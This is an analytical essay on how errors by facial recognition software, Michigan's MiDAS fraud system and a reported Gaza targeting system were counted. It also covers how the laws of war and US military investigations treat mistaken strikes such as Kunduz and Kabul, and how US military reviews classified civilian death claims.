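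A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Its terms govern the people who act on a match and set neither a threshold nor a maximum error rate. This approach is reasonable because a stricter threshold would still match some lookalikes, while a detective who checks where the suspect was that day can rule them out. The rule about missing photographs does address the software's reliability. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returned only one, there is reason to doubt the match.

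Detroit's police bought their facial recognition software in 2017 and had no policy on its use for two years. They used it 28 times in 2024, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down*. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the department had completed the audit. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for a wrongful arrest, but they don't show that the remaining searches are more reliable.

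The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. His lawsuit alleges that police obtained the warrant with a facial recognition match and a lineup, without telling the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular or that a search of licence plate records had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software gave the match a similarity score of 93%. The score measures how alike two pictures are. It is easy to misread as a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit, but that chance also depends on how many similar faces were in the database and whether the culprit was in it.

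In another Florida case, Jalil Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail, until he produced time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina at the time of the theft. Common Dreams reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office objected to the description "police AI misidentification" and called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox". That is probably a fair account of the software's role, but it makes it harder to explain why the rest of the investigation failed. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they are only leads.

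A written policy may not be enough to stop this. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud. Vizcay Osorio alleges in his complaint that the detective's department already had a policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits.

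The ACLU counts Dillon among 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false match. The number is a minimum, because police don't always disclose that they used the software. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes a woman who spent six months in jail after Maryland police hid their reliance on a match from the court. The count is not an error rate, because there is no corresponding total of searches or of arrests that proved correct. It can't show whether police make more or fewer wrongful arrests with the software than without it.

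### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state designed the $52 million system to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review, Bridge Michigan reports. People accused of fraud through MiDAS faced penalties of four times the disputed benefits, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

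The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding cases by computer alone in August 2015 and later reviewed its fraud findings. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, which the agency published in 2017, gives the results for cases that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
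| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported the better-known figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases. Each of these percentages is the share of accusations that proved wrong. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of honest claimants whom the system screened but did not accuse.

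The cause seems to have been a rule rather than a finely balanced threshold. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in which they claimed benefits. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, states that this kind of averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals by then among cases in which staff had been involved.

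Errors like these aren't independent, because one bad rule repeats the same mistake thousands of times. Officials could have estimated the number of errors by sampling, though not from a threshold. Because 85% of findings were wrong, a check of 20 random cases would have turned up about 17 bad ones. Records cited by Government Technology show that officials should have known of a problem with the data more than a year before they stopped. Sander Levin, a member of Congress who had pressed for the review, called the system "completely reckless", according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

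Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so MiDAS may have been much better at finding overpayments than the 85% suggests. But the state was punishing people for fraud, which requires intent, and a mismatch in wage records is weak evidence of intent.

Decisions involving people were also often reversed. The reversal rate was 44% in cases where investigators were involved, and in a separate year administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. Neither figure is a clean measure of human error, because the computer had started the investigators' cases and claimants often bring new facts to an appeal. Still, the figures suggest that involving a person helped but did not make the accusations reliable.

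Michigan investigated the individual findings, refunded more than $20.8 million and hired a consultant to examine the software. Officials disclosed much less about who had approved the design and why nobody had tested it. Government Technology reported that they refused to explain how the false accusations happened. The state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017. Her successor, Michelle Beebe, said she wanted to fix problems, "not to place blame or take credit". A court settlement made the main repair, human verification, binding, so people who had been wrongly accused secured a lasting change even without a public account of who was responsible.

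### The reported 10% in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), a joint investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call, describes a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Its sources are six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender was trained on data about known militants and scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers rely on its output. One officer said that it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

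The 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly identified, which corresponds to a precision of 90%. If 37,000 people were marked, 3,700 of them would have been wrongly identified. If the 10% came from a sample of 300 people, chance alone would put the plausible range at roughly 2,400 to 5,000. Because 3,700 is less than 0.2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, a defender of the system could have quoted a false positive rate below 0.2%. These figures count everyone wrongly marked, whether or not they were killed.

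The true share of wrong marks may also have differed from the sample's. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold would normally make a larger share of the marks wrong, so a check made at a higher threshold would no longer apply. It was also unclear who counted as a Hamas operative. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants.

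Two of the officers defended the method. One argued that there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant, and B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s comparison with human judgement is a serious argument, but it would need a measured human error rate and a real check on each mark to support it. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man, which could not have caught a civilian man marked by mistake.

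Much of the harm would have gone uncounted even if the classifier had been perfect. Two sources told +972 Magazine that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and it often struck targets at home. Under the 10% figure, a strike that killed a correctly identified militant and his whole family did not count as an error.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the central claim. They told the Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. They said that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders must assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. According to the NZ Herald, the IDF have also said that their tools reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. The denial is hard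 to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, also reported by +972 Magazine, in which the head of an army data science centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. However, he was speaking about a system used in 2021, and he also said that people made the final decisions.

The only test of the algorithm in these accounts is the army's own reported sample, which it used to approve the system. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model once it was in use. In its statement, the IDF promises thorough examinations of "exceptional incidents". If the officers' account is true, investigators looking at a single strike would find that one man had been mistaken for another, and could reasonably call it an accident. To find the accepted error rate, they would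 need the sample results and the record of who changed the threshold.

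## When a mistaken strike is a violation or a crime

Calling a strike on the wrong man an accident doesn't make it lawful. An unintended killing can be lawful, violate the law of war without being a crime, or be a war crime, depending largely on what the attackers knew and how hard they tried to find out.

### The rules for an attack

International humanitarian law limits how armies may fight. Under its rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from combatants and may not target civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with its military advantage. The rule on precautions requires them to take feasible steps to check that the target is military and to keep harm to civilians low. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, points out that because of qualifiers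 such as "feasible", some deaths can be preventable without any attack planner being legally at fault. A death toll alone therefore doesn't show that an attack was unlawful.

A breach of these rules by a country's armed forces is a violation by that state. A war crime is a serious breach for which a court can punish an individual, and it requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), by the law professor Hathaway and the investigative journalist Khan, uses the four mental states in American criminal law: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. Most legal arguments about mistaken strikes are about recklessness.

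### Four events that people call mistakes

On 13 July 2025 an Israeli strike hit people queueing for water in the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza. A local hospital counted ten dead, six of them children, according to the BBC's *Gaza father's outrage after Israeli strike kills son 'searching for sip'* (2025). The Israeli military said it had aimed at a Palestinian Islamic Jihad militant, but that "a technical error with the munition" had made it land dozens of metres from the target. Euronews' *Six children killed in Gaza strike, Israeli army cites 'technical error'* (2025) also quotes the phrase "technical malfunction". The military said it was reviewing the incident. The father of one of the dead boys rejected the military's account and said Israel had meant to send a message.

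If the military's account is true, the munition malfunctioned in the strict sense and nobody aimed at the queue. But the planners may still have taken too few precautions. A UN official told the BBC that children in Gaza queued for water by the roadside every morning, so a crowd was foreseeable. If the planners also knew that this type of munition sometimes lands dozens of metres off target, they had reason to treat the people in the queue as at risk.

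A strike can also be mistaken because someone misidentified the target, even if the weapon hit what its crew aimed at. In 1999 a US bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office because of an outdated map, an explanation China rejected. An investigator would have learned very little about that mistake by examining the bomb.

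Sometimes the target is military but the attackers don't detect the civilians nearby. In March 2019, a US commander authorised strikes at Baghuz, Syria, after receiving confirmation that there were no civilians in the area. The confirmation was wrong, and the strikes killed dozens of women and children, according to Hathaway and Khan. An investigator would need to find out who had looked for civilians, with what equipment and for how long.

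Harm that attackers expect and accept isn't a mistake, although officials may express regret for it in the same words. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, describes a briefing in which a general said officers had approved the death of one civilian as proportional before a US strike on al-Jinah, also in Syria. The general insisted that only that person, probably a child, had died. But the attackers had also failed to identify religious buildings in the area, so a single strike can combine an accepted death with a mistake.

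### The argument from missing intent

In October 2015 the crew of a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban compound. General Joseph Votel, who presented the military's findings, said that the lack of intention "takes it out of the realm of being considered a war crime", according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). His argument has two premises: that a war crime against civilians requires an intention to attack them, and that someone who believes a hospital is a Taliban compound has no such intention. The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first depends on what the law counts as intention.

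Hathaway and Khan surveyed how international courts have ruled on the mental state a war crime requires. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross, an influential interpreter of the laws of war, reads that word as covering a person who isn't certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, and ruled that recklessness is enough but mere negligence is not. Judges repeated the ruling in later cases. In 2013 the Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted a similar standard, awareness of a "substantial likelihood", for people who aid others' crimes.

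These rulings undermine Votel's first premise, but they aren't uniform. The Yugoslav tribunal rejected recklessness as a standard for one form of murder. The cases also differ a good deal from Kunduz, since they concern acts such as sustained shelling of civilians, killings in prison camps and helping others commit crimes.

A closer comparison is a NATO attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, in 1999. The pilot's first bomb hit a train that he hadn't known was coming. He saw that the bridge was still standing and fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor accepted that recklessness could be enough for a crime, but its members disagreed about whether the pilot's decision to fire again, made in seconds, was reckless. They agreed not to recommend an investigation.

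The opposing reading relies on the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Unless another provision sets a different standard, the statute requires "intent and knowledge", and a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes either. An honest belief that a target is military is therefore enough for an acquittal, even if unreasonable. The drafters considered including recklessness but left it out, and some scholars infer from this that recklessness isn't enough for war crimes in general.

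Hathaway and Khan reply that the court is a last resort for the gravest crimes, so its founders had reason to set a higher bar than other courts use. The statute also provides that it doesn't limit international law outside the court. This answers the inference well, but the court still could not convict a reckless attacker, and an attacker who checks less for civilians would have a better defence. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale cite the legal scholar Adil Haque, who notes that the court would have to acquit a combatant who never paused to consider whether civilians were present.

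Jens Ohlin, another legal scholar, argues that if recklessness counts as intent, every lawful attack that foreseeably kills bystanders becomes a crime, because the attacker knows that they will die. He would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan regard harm to bystanders as a separate issue, with good reason. An attacker who doesn't care whether a building is a barracks or a hospital is reckless about the target itself. If the attacker knows it is a barracks but expects to kill someone next door, the attack must satisfy the rule of proportionality. If it does, the law treats the risk to bystanders as justified, so taking it isn't reckless.

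| The attacker's state of mind | Violation by the state | Crime under the Galić standard | Crime under the Rome Statute's general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly and reasonably believes the target is military | Generally no | No | No |
| Honestly believes it, but after careless checks | Yes | No | No |
| Knows of a substantial, unjustified risk that it is civilian, and attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
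| Knows that it is civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A measured error rate could move a case from the second row to the third. Officers who know that a system marks the wrong target one time in ten, as the Israeli officers using Lavender reportedly did, can't easily say they were unaware of the risk. The dispute would then be about whether the risk was justified. Hathaway and Khan don't settle the law on military AI, but they ask whether a state must detect and fix the errors of such systems.

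### Two airliners

In July 2014, pro-Russian separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed all 298 people on board. They probably believed it was a Ukrainian military transport. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in 2022, in their absence, reasoning that anyone who shoots down a military aircraft also intends to kill the people in it. The mistake would have mattered more for soldiers with a legal right to fight, because killing enemy soldiers in war is generally not murder.

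Lawyers disagree about whether it was also a war crime. Kevin Jon Heller thinks it was not, because the separatists' belief was honest. William Burke-White argues that it was if they failed to take basic steps to verify the target. His test would make a failure to take precautions a crime in itself, which comes close to punishing negligence. Under the Galić standard, a prosecutor would need more, such as evidence that the crew knew airliners used the route and fired anyway.

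In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. Its government first blamed mechanical problems and then admitted "human error". The admission shifted investigators' attention from the aircraft and the airline to Iran's own air defences.

Hathaway and Khan summarise an analysis by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who asked whether the mistake in the second explanation was honest and whether it was reasonable. He concluded that even if Iran's mistake was honest, it wasn't reasonable, so Iran had violated the victims' human rights. The law of armed conflict did not apply, because Iran wasn't at war with any of the countries involved. Hathaway and Khan observe that his test is closer to negligence than to recklessness. Milanovic used it to judge a state, and it would be a severe test for convicting a person.

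### When the state is responsible and no individual is

Milanovic could reach his conclusion without identifying a guilty officer, because a state can breach its duties through the combined conduct of people who are each innocent of any crime. Margulies gives the example of a commander who has only blurry video because the army managed its supplies badly. Better video isn't feasible for the commander, who can't reorganise the supply chain while planning an attack, but it was feasible for the army. Similarly, an intelligence agency may wrongly list a man as a terrorist leader, and the officer who receives the list may have no practical way to check it.

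Margulies argues that the treaty duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians covers these failures of supply, training and intelligence. He acknowledges that most analysts discuss the duty as it applies to individual planners, and that his version would require only good-faith efforts from states. Hathaway and Khan draw a similar duty from the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for the rules.

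A state that breaks the rules owes full reparation, which includes compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. States must also investigate possible violations and prosecute where there is enough evidence. But governments often make *ex gratia* payments without admitting legal liability, so a family can receive money even if no one has decided whether the strike was lawful.

### The hospital in Kunduz

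Late on 2 October 2015, Afghan forces trying to retake Kunduz from the Taliban asked for American air support. The US military sent an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that fires from its side. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* (Meier and Hill, 2018), by two US Army lawyers writing in a personal capacity, recounts what followed. The coordinates from the Afghan forces led the crew to an open field, so the crew searched for a building matching a description relayed by a controller on the ground. They settled on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), about 400 metres from the intended target. One crew member noticed that another building, the correct one, also fitted the description. The crew tried several times to clarify which was meant, and the exchange led them back to the hospital.

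The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. and fired more than 200 rounds. MSF staff began telling US officials at about 2:19 that the hospital was under attack, but the firing continued until about 2:38. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reported 42 deaths, including 14 of its staff. The military's investigators, who relied mainly on MSF for their figures, had found at least 30.

Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the inquiry, and investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses. US Central Command (CENTCOM) published the results in April 2016. Its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that MSF had supplied the right coordinates and that the military had entered them in its no-strike list, a database of sites not to attack. The crew had no ready access to that database during the strike, and the hospital had no internationally recognised medical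 symbol that they could easily see at night. The investigators judged that several US personnel took inadequate steps after MSF's warnings.

CENTCOM (2016) blamed "a combination of human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures", and said fatigue also contributed. The inquiry identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. Their commanders imposed measures ranging from counselling and retraining to written reprimands and removal from command. They brought no criminal charges, because the errors were unintentional and there were mitigating factors such as the equipment failures.

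CENTCOM also reported that some of those involved in the Kunduz strike had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not call this a war crime, a label it said was "typically reserved for intentional acts". In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, Campbell (2015), the US commander in Afghanistan, had called the strike a "tragic, but avoidable accident". Calling it avoidable leaves open the possibility of negligence or recklessness.

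Meier and Hill think a prosecution would probably have failed, but they call CENTCOM's statement about intentional acts inaccurate as a general rule, because the United States accepts that serious negligence can be enough for some grave breaches. They grant that the statement was closer to the law governing the kind of conflict then under way in Afghanistan.

Their other criticism is that investigators never addressed whether a crew member or commander had a legal duty to check the no-strike list by hand. Anyone who neglected such a duty might have lost the right to plead ignorance of what the building was. Investigators may have overlooked this question because they assumed that the absence of intent ruled out a crime. In 2017 the Army issued guidance for its lawyers on how an unintentional error can become a crime.

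The known facts support arguments both for and against recklessness. The crew's attempts to clarify the target suggest that they cared whether it was the right one. But they also had reason to doubt that it was, because the coordinates led to a field and two buildings fitted the same description. Alex Whiting, another scholar in Hathaway and Khan's survey, writes that the clearest case of recklessness would be a commander who had time to reflect and was indifferent to whether targets were civilian.

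The finding of error did lead to specific remedies, none of which required a finding that anyone had committed a crime. The military checked the coordinates of MSF's hospital and similar sites, began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off, and gave MSF a direct line to its command centre. It trained more than 9,000 personnel in the rules, paid condolence money to more than 170 individuals and families, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

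### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, US forces tracked a white Toyota Corolla through Kabul for about eight hours. A bombing by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members days earlier, and analysts believed the car carried explosives for another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. US forces fired a missile that killed him, two other adults and seven children.

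On 10 September, *The New York Times* published an investigation concluding that the dead were civilians. A week later, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, admitted it. He said the military had struck the car "in the earnest belief" that it was an imminent threat, according to PBS.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. One error was that nobody noticed a child in the footage. Lambert's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said's team found signs of a child in footage from two minutes before the strike. Said found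 no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence. He called the failures "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

The finding on the Kabul strike was more lenient than the one on Kunduz, where the military accepted that its people had broken the law of armed conflict. In both cases a crew accurately hit a target that somebody had misidentified. The full Kabul report is classified, so outsiders can't check why the legal conclusions differ.

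In December 2021 the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said he expected no one to face personal accountability. He described "a breakdown in process and execution in procedural events" and denied that negligence, misconduct or poor leadership had caused the breakdown, Good Morning America reports. His denial went further than Said's finding, which ruled out only *criminal* negligence. Ordinary carelessness could still have led to reprimands like those after Kunduz. Human Rights Watch (2021) called the decision unsurprising but "deeply troubling" and urged Congress to consider reforming the military's justice system.

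Said recommended better communication, measures against confirmation bias, and a review of how the military assesses the risk to civilians before a strike. Just Security objected that his recommendations covered only strikes in self-defence against imminent threats, although the same errors of judgement can occur in other strikes.

In January 2023 *The New York Times* published findings from 66 partly redacted pages that it had obtained through a lawsuit. The pages came from an earlier CENTCOM investigation, which the military began shortly after the strike and never completed, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). They gave more detail about the bias that Said had described. For instance, analysts misinterpreted a package that someone loaded into the car, according to the *Times* account quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives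 lost in botched US drone strike*.

The records also showed that the military knew within hours that it had killed civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Yet officials had at first said publicly that there were no indications of civilian deaths. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* concluded that they had lied. Proving that would require showing that the people who made the statements knew of the internal assessments. Said had attributed the early false statements to haste and found no sign of officials "twisting information". Haste is a less complete explanation now that the records show the military already had better information.

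### Honest mistakes and what commanders could know

The Pentagon called the Kabul strike an "honest mistake". The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that this phrase makes regret seem appropriate but not guilt. In their view, people can deserve blame for harm they didn't intend if their conduct shows too little concern for those they harmed, as when someone fails to notice a civilian because they didn't care enough to look.

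They propose judging how much care is enough by a Principle of the Moral Equality of Non-combatants, under which a military should take at least as much care over foreign civilians as it would demand from an enemy whose operations endangered its own civilians. They argue that US practice falls far short of this standard and that few if any civilian deaths from drone strikes are honest mistakes. They also cite the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that civilian deaths rose and fell as the US military changed its rules of engagement, so the deaths are at least partly within the military's control.

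Their conclusion is more convincing for the institution than for each person in it. They acknowledge that drone pilots rarely know why someone has selected a target, so a pilot may act on a sincere and reasonable belief. "Few if any" is a claim about a large number of strikes, and Kabul alone can't establish it. Failing to fix a known defect doesn't always show indifference either, since an organisation may be incompetent or short of money.

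Commanders' main defence is that a court should judge them on what they reasonably knew at the time. They have to decide before the facts are clear, and a court that judged them by what emerged later could punish them for bad luck. The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg found that this was not a crime, because the facts as they appeared to him could have justified the decision. The ruling concerned the destruction of property, but Meier and Hill apply its principle to targeting. They argue that an unintentional error should be criminal only if it amounts to plain incompetence or an abuse of discretion, and the person was also culpably negligent.

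This defence doesn't protect a commander who made no effort to check the facts. The Army guidance that Meier and Hill describe includes a duty to take reasonable steps to identify a target. The lawyer Yasmin Naqvi similarly reads the Rendulic ruling as protecting a belief only if it is sincere and a reasonable commander could have held it after a good-faith effort to check.

Critics and defenders can therefore agree that a crew that acted reasonably on poor information is not at fault. The remaining question is who was responsible for the information. Said raised that question about Kabul when he described an "aggregate process breakdown", because people design military processes and decide how to staff them. Kirby closed it by also ruling out poor leadership. The Pentagon promised the victims' family money and help moving to the United States, but by August 2022 only 11 of the 144 people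 it had agreed to help had arrived, according to their lawyer.

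## How US military records classify civilian deaths

The strikes in Kunduz and Kabul led to long investigations by senior officers. Most claims that an American strike killed civilians get a civilian harm assessment, a much smaller military review of whether the strike hurt civilians. During the air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, assessors classified these claims as "credible" or "non-credible". A claim was credible if a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The terms describe the evidence of harm, so a credible finding does not establish why people died or whether anyone was at fault.

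### From a claim to a finding

The US-led coalition assessed claims dating back to 2014, and an executive order by President Obama in 2016 standardised the process. Based on the accounts that Hathaway and Khan give, a typical assessment went through these steps:

1. Someone reported possible harm. It could be a charity, a journalist, a person posting on social media, or the unit that carried out the strike, if its crew spotted civilians in the footage. Airwars submitted most of the claims in the records.
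2. An officer checked whether the claim had enough detail, such as a specific location and a date within a 48-hour range, and closed it if not.
3. The officer searched the coalition's strike logs for an attack at that time and place. The claim usually ended here if nothing matched, or if too many strikes did.
4. If one strike matched, assessors watched any video of it and read the crew's chat messages and the intelligence behind the target.
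5. An officer decided whether the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

After a credible finding, assessors usually considered whether the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict and the military's own rules, whether anyone should face discipline, and whether to pay the family. They could also recommend a full investigation. After a non-credible finding, they generally did none of this, so the decision about whether harm had occurred also determined whether anyone would examine the conduct that led to it. The public got a short summary, often a single sentence.

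### The Civilian Casualty Files

These details are public because the journalist Azmat Khan began requesting the assessments under freedom of information law in 2017 and sued the Pentagon for them in 2018. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) reports on 1,311 assessments of strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had found 216 of the claims credible. *The New York Times* published most of the records as the Civilian Casualty Files.

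Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the cases they judged credible. No record included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and only one mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement. The military made fewer than a dozen condolence payments, although many survivors had disabilities that required expensive care.

Captain Bill Urban, a CENTCOM spokesman, told Khan that an honest mistake made on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. That is a fair summary of the law for individuals, but someone has to establish that the mistake was honest and the information was the best available. An investigation might have done so, but nobody recommended one in about nine out of ten credible cases.

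### What reporters found at the sites

Khan also visited the sites of 60 strikes that the military had found credible. At 35 of them, she located the exact point of impact and found survivors and witnesses. The table compares the factors in the military's records with those at the sites she visited. A strike can have more than one factor.

| What went wrong | In the military's records | At the sites visited |
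|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, and nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, and nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| The strike set off other explosives | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| Someone entered the target area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, but 10% of casualties | – |

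Both figures in the last row come from the military's own records. People who walked or drove into the target area usually died one or two at a time, so they account for many cases but few casualties. An officer who counted cases would conclude that this was the military's main problem, but one who counted casualties would worry more about secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb ignites nearby explosives or fuel.

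Video helps explain why the military recorded so many of these cases. The camera is on the target while a weapon is in the air, so a person who walks into view is easy to see. Aerial video often misses people inside a building, in a car or under a market awning, both before and after the strike. If the crew has mistaken a man for a fighter, he may be in plain view, but the footage of his death may not reveal the mistake. An assessor would need evidence from another source, such as his family or employer.

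Assessors rarely had such evidence. They visited the site of one strike and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Crews filmed the aftermath mainly to check whether they had damaged the enemy, and the footage often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show rescuers bringing out bodies. Urban replied that investigators may be unable to visit sites in hostile territory. This was an obstacle while ISIS held Mosul, but it doesn't explain why assessors interviewed so few people when, according to Hathaway and Khan, journalists and others had tried to put them in touch with witnesses.

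The source of a claim also affected how many deaths the military counted. *Finalist*, a Pulitzer Prizes page that reprints Khan's articles, compares two groups of credible cases. When a claim came from an earlier investigation on the ground by journalists or charities, the military's death toll roughly matched outside reporting. In the other cases, Khan found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged. This suggests that the military could count fairly accurately when it had evidence from the ground.

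The comparison between the records and the sites has several weaknesses. The records cover one campaign. Khan had received fewer than half of the coalition's assessments, which numbered at least 2,866, and many of those she had were incomplete. Assessors often gave no precise cause, so Khan and her colleagues had to infer one from the narrative. The ground sample was also small, and it was not random because she needed sites she could locate and people who had survived. If the percentages refer to the 35 sites where she found witnesses, 17% is only six strikes, and even a random sample of 35 sites would be consistent with a true share of about 8% to 33%.

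The direction of the gap is easier to trust than its size. In 2018, Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague wrote that a military with few troops on the ground should expect to undercount misidentifications. An earlier survey by Khan and a sociologist avoided one weakness of the files by starting with strikes rather than claims. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, they examined 103 airstrikes in part of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian, a rate 31 times higher than the Pentagon had claimed.

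### How missing evidence became a finding

Officers closed about a quarter of the non-credible claims for lack of detail. They rejected more than half because the logs contained no matching strike, or because there were too many possible matches and too little information to choose between them.

Searching the logs made sense as a first step only if the logs were reliable, and some assessors knew they were not. Hathaway and Khan quote one who wrote that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". For a target about 11 kilometres north of Raqqa, the military gave Airwars coordinates more than 100 kilometres away, in a field where satellite images show no buildings. In another case, an officer rejected a claim about an attack in the al-Shifa neighbourhood of Mosul on the grounds that there had been no strike there. When the military assessed a second claim about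 the same attack, it found the strike and concluded that ten civilians had died.

Missing video could have the same effect. After a claim that 12 civilians had died in al-Bab, Syria, in February 2017, an officer found three strikes in the area but no footage or chat logs, and closed the case. The coalition announced that there was "insufficient information available" but did not mention that the missing information was its own records. In a case from Mosul, an officer was about to reject a claim when, after several requests, he obtained footage that showed civilians in the blast. He wrote that he would otherwise have found the evidence insufficient.

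With only two categories, officers would record "non-credible" both when they had good evidence that nobody was hurt and when they had no evidence at all. A third category, such as "inconclusive", would have separated these cases. Some of the roughly 1,100 rejections were probably right, since claims can be mistaken or concern strikes the military didn't carry out, but the total is not a count of false claims.

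New evidence did not always change the finding. In July 2017 Airwars reported that a strike in Mosul's Dhubat neighbourhood had killed civilians, and the military rejected the claim for lack of detail. *The New York Times* then supplied the exact location and dozens of pages of evidence. In 2020 the military rejected the claim again, saying it had carried out no strikes in the area, although its own experts in Qatar had already placed a coalition strike about 30 metres from the coordinates.

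Assessors also had to decide whether the dead were civilians. After the 2019 strikes at Baghuz, CENTCOM acknowledged the deaths of 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 people killed as civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. The military could therefore accept that it had killed someone but leave them out of the civilian toll because their status was uncertain.

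### Four strikes in Tabqa

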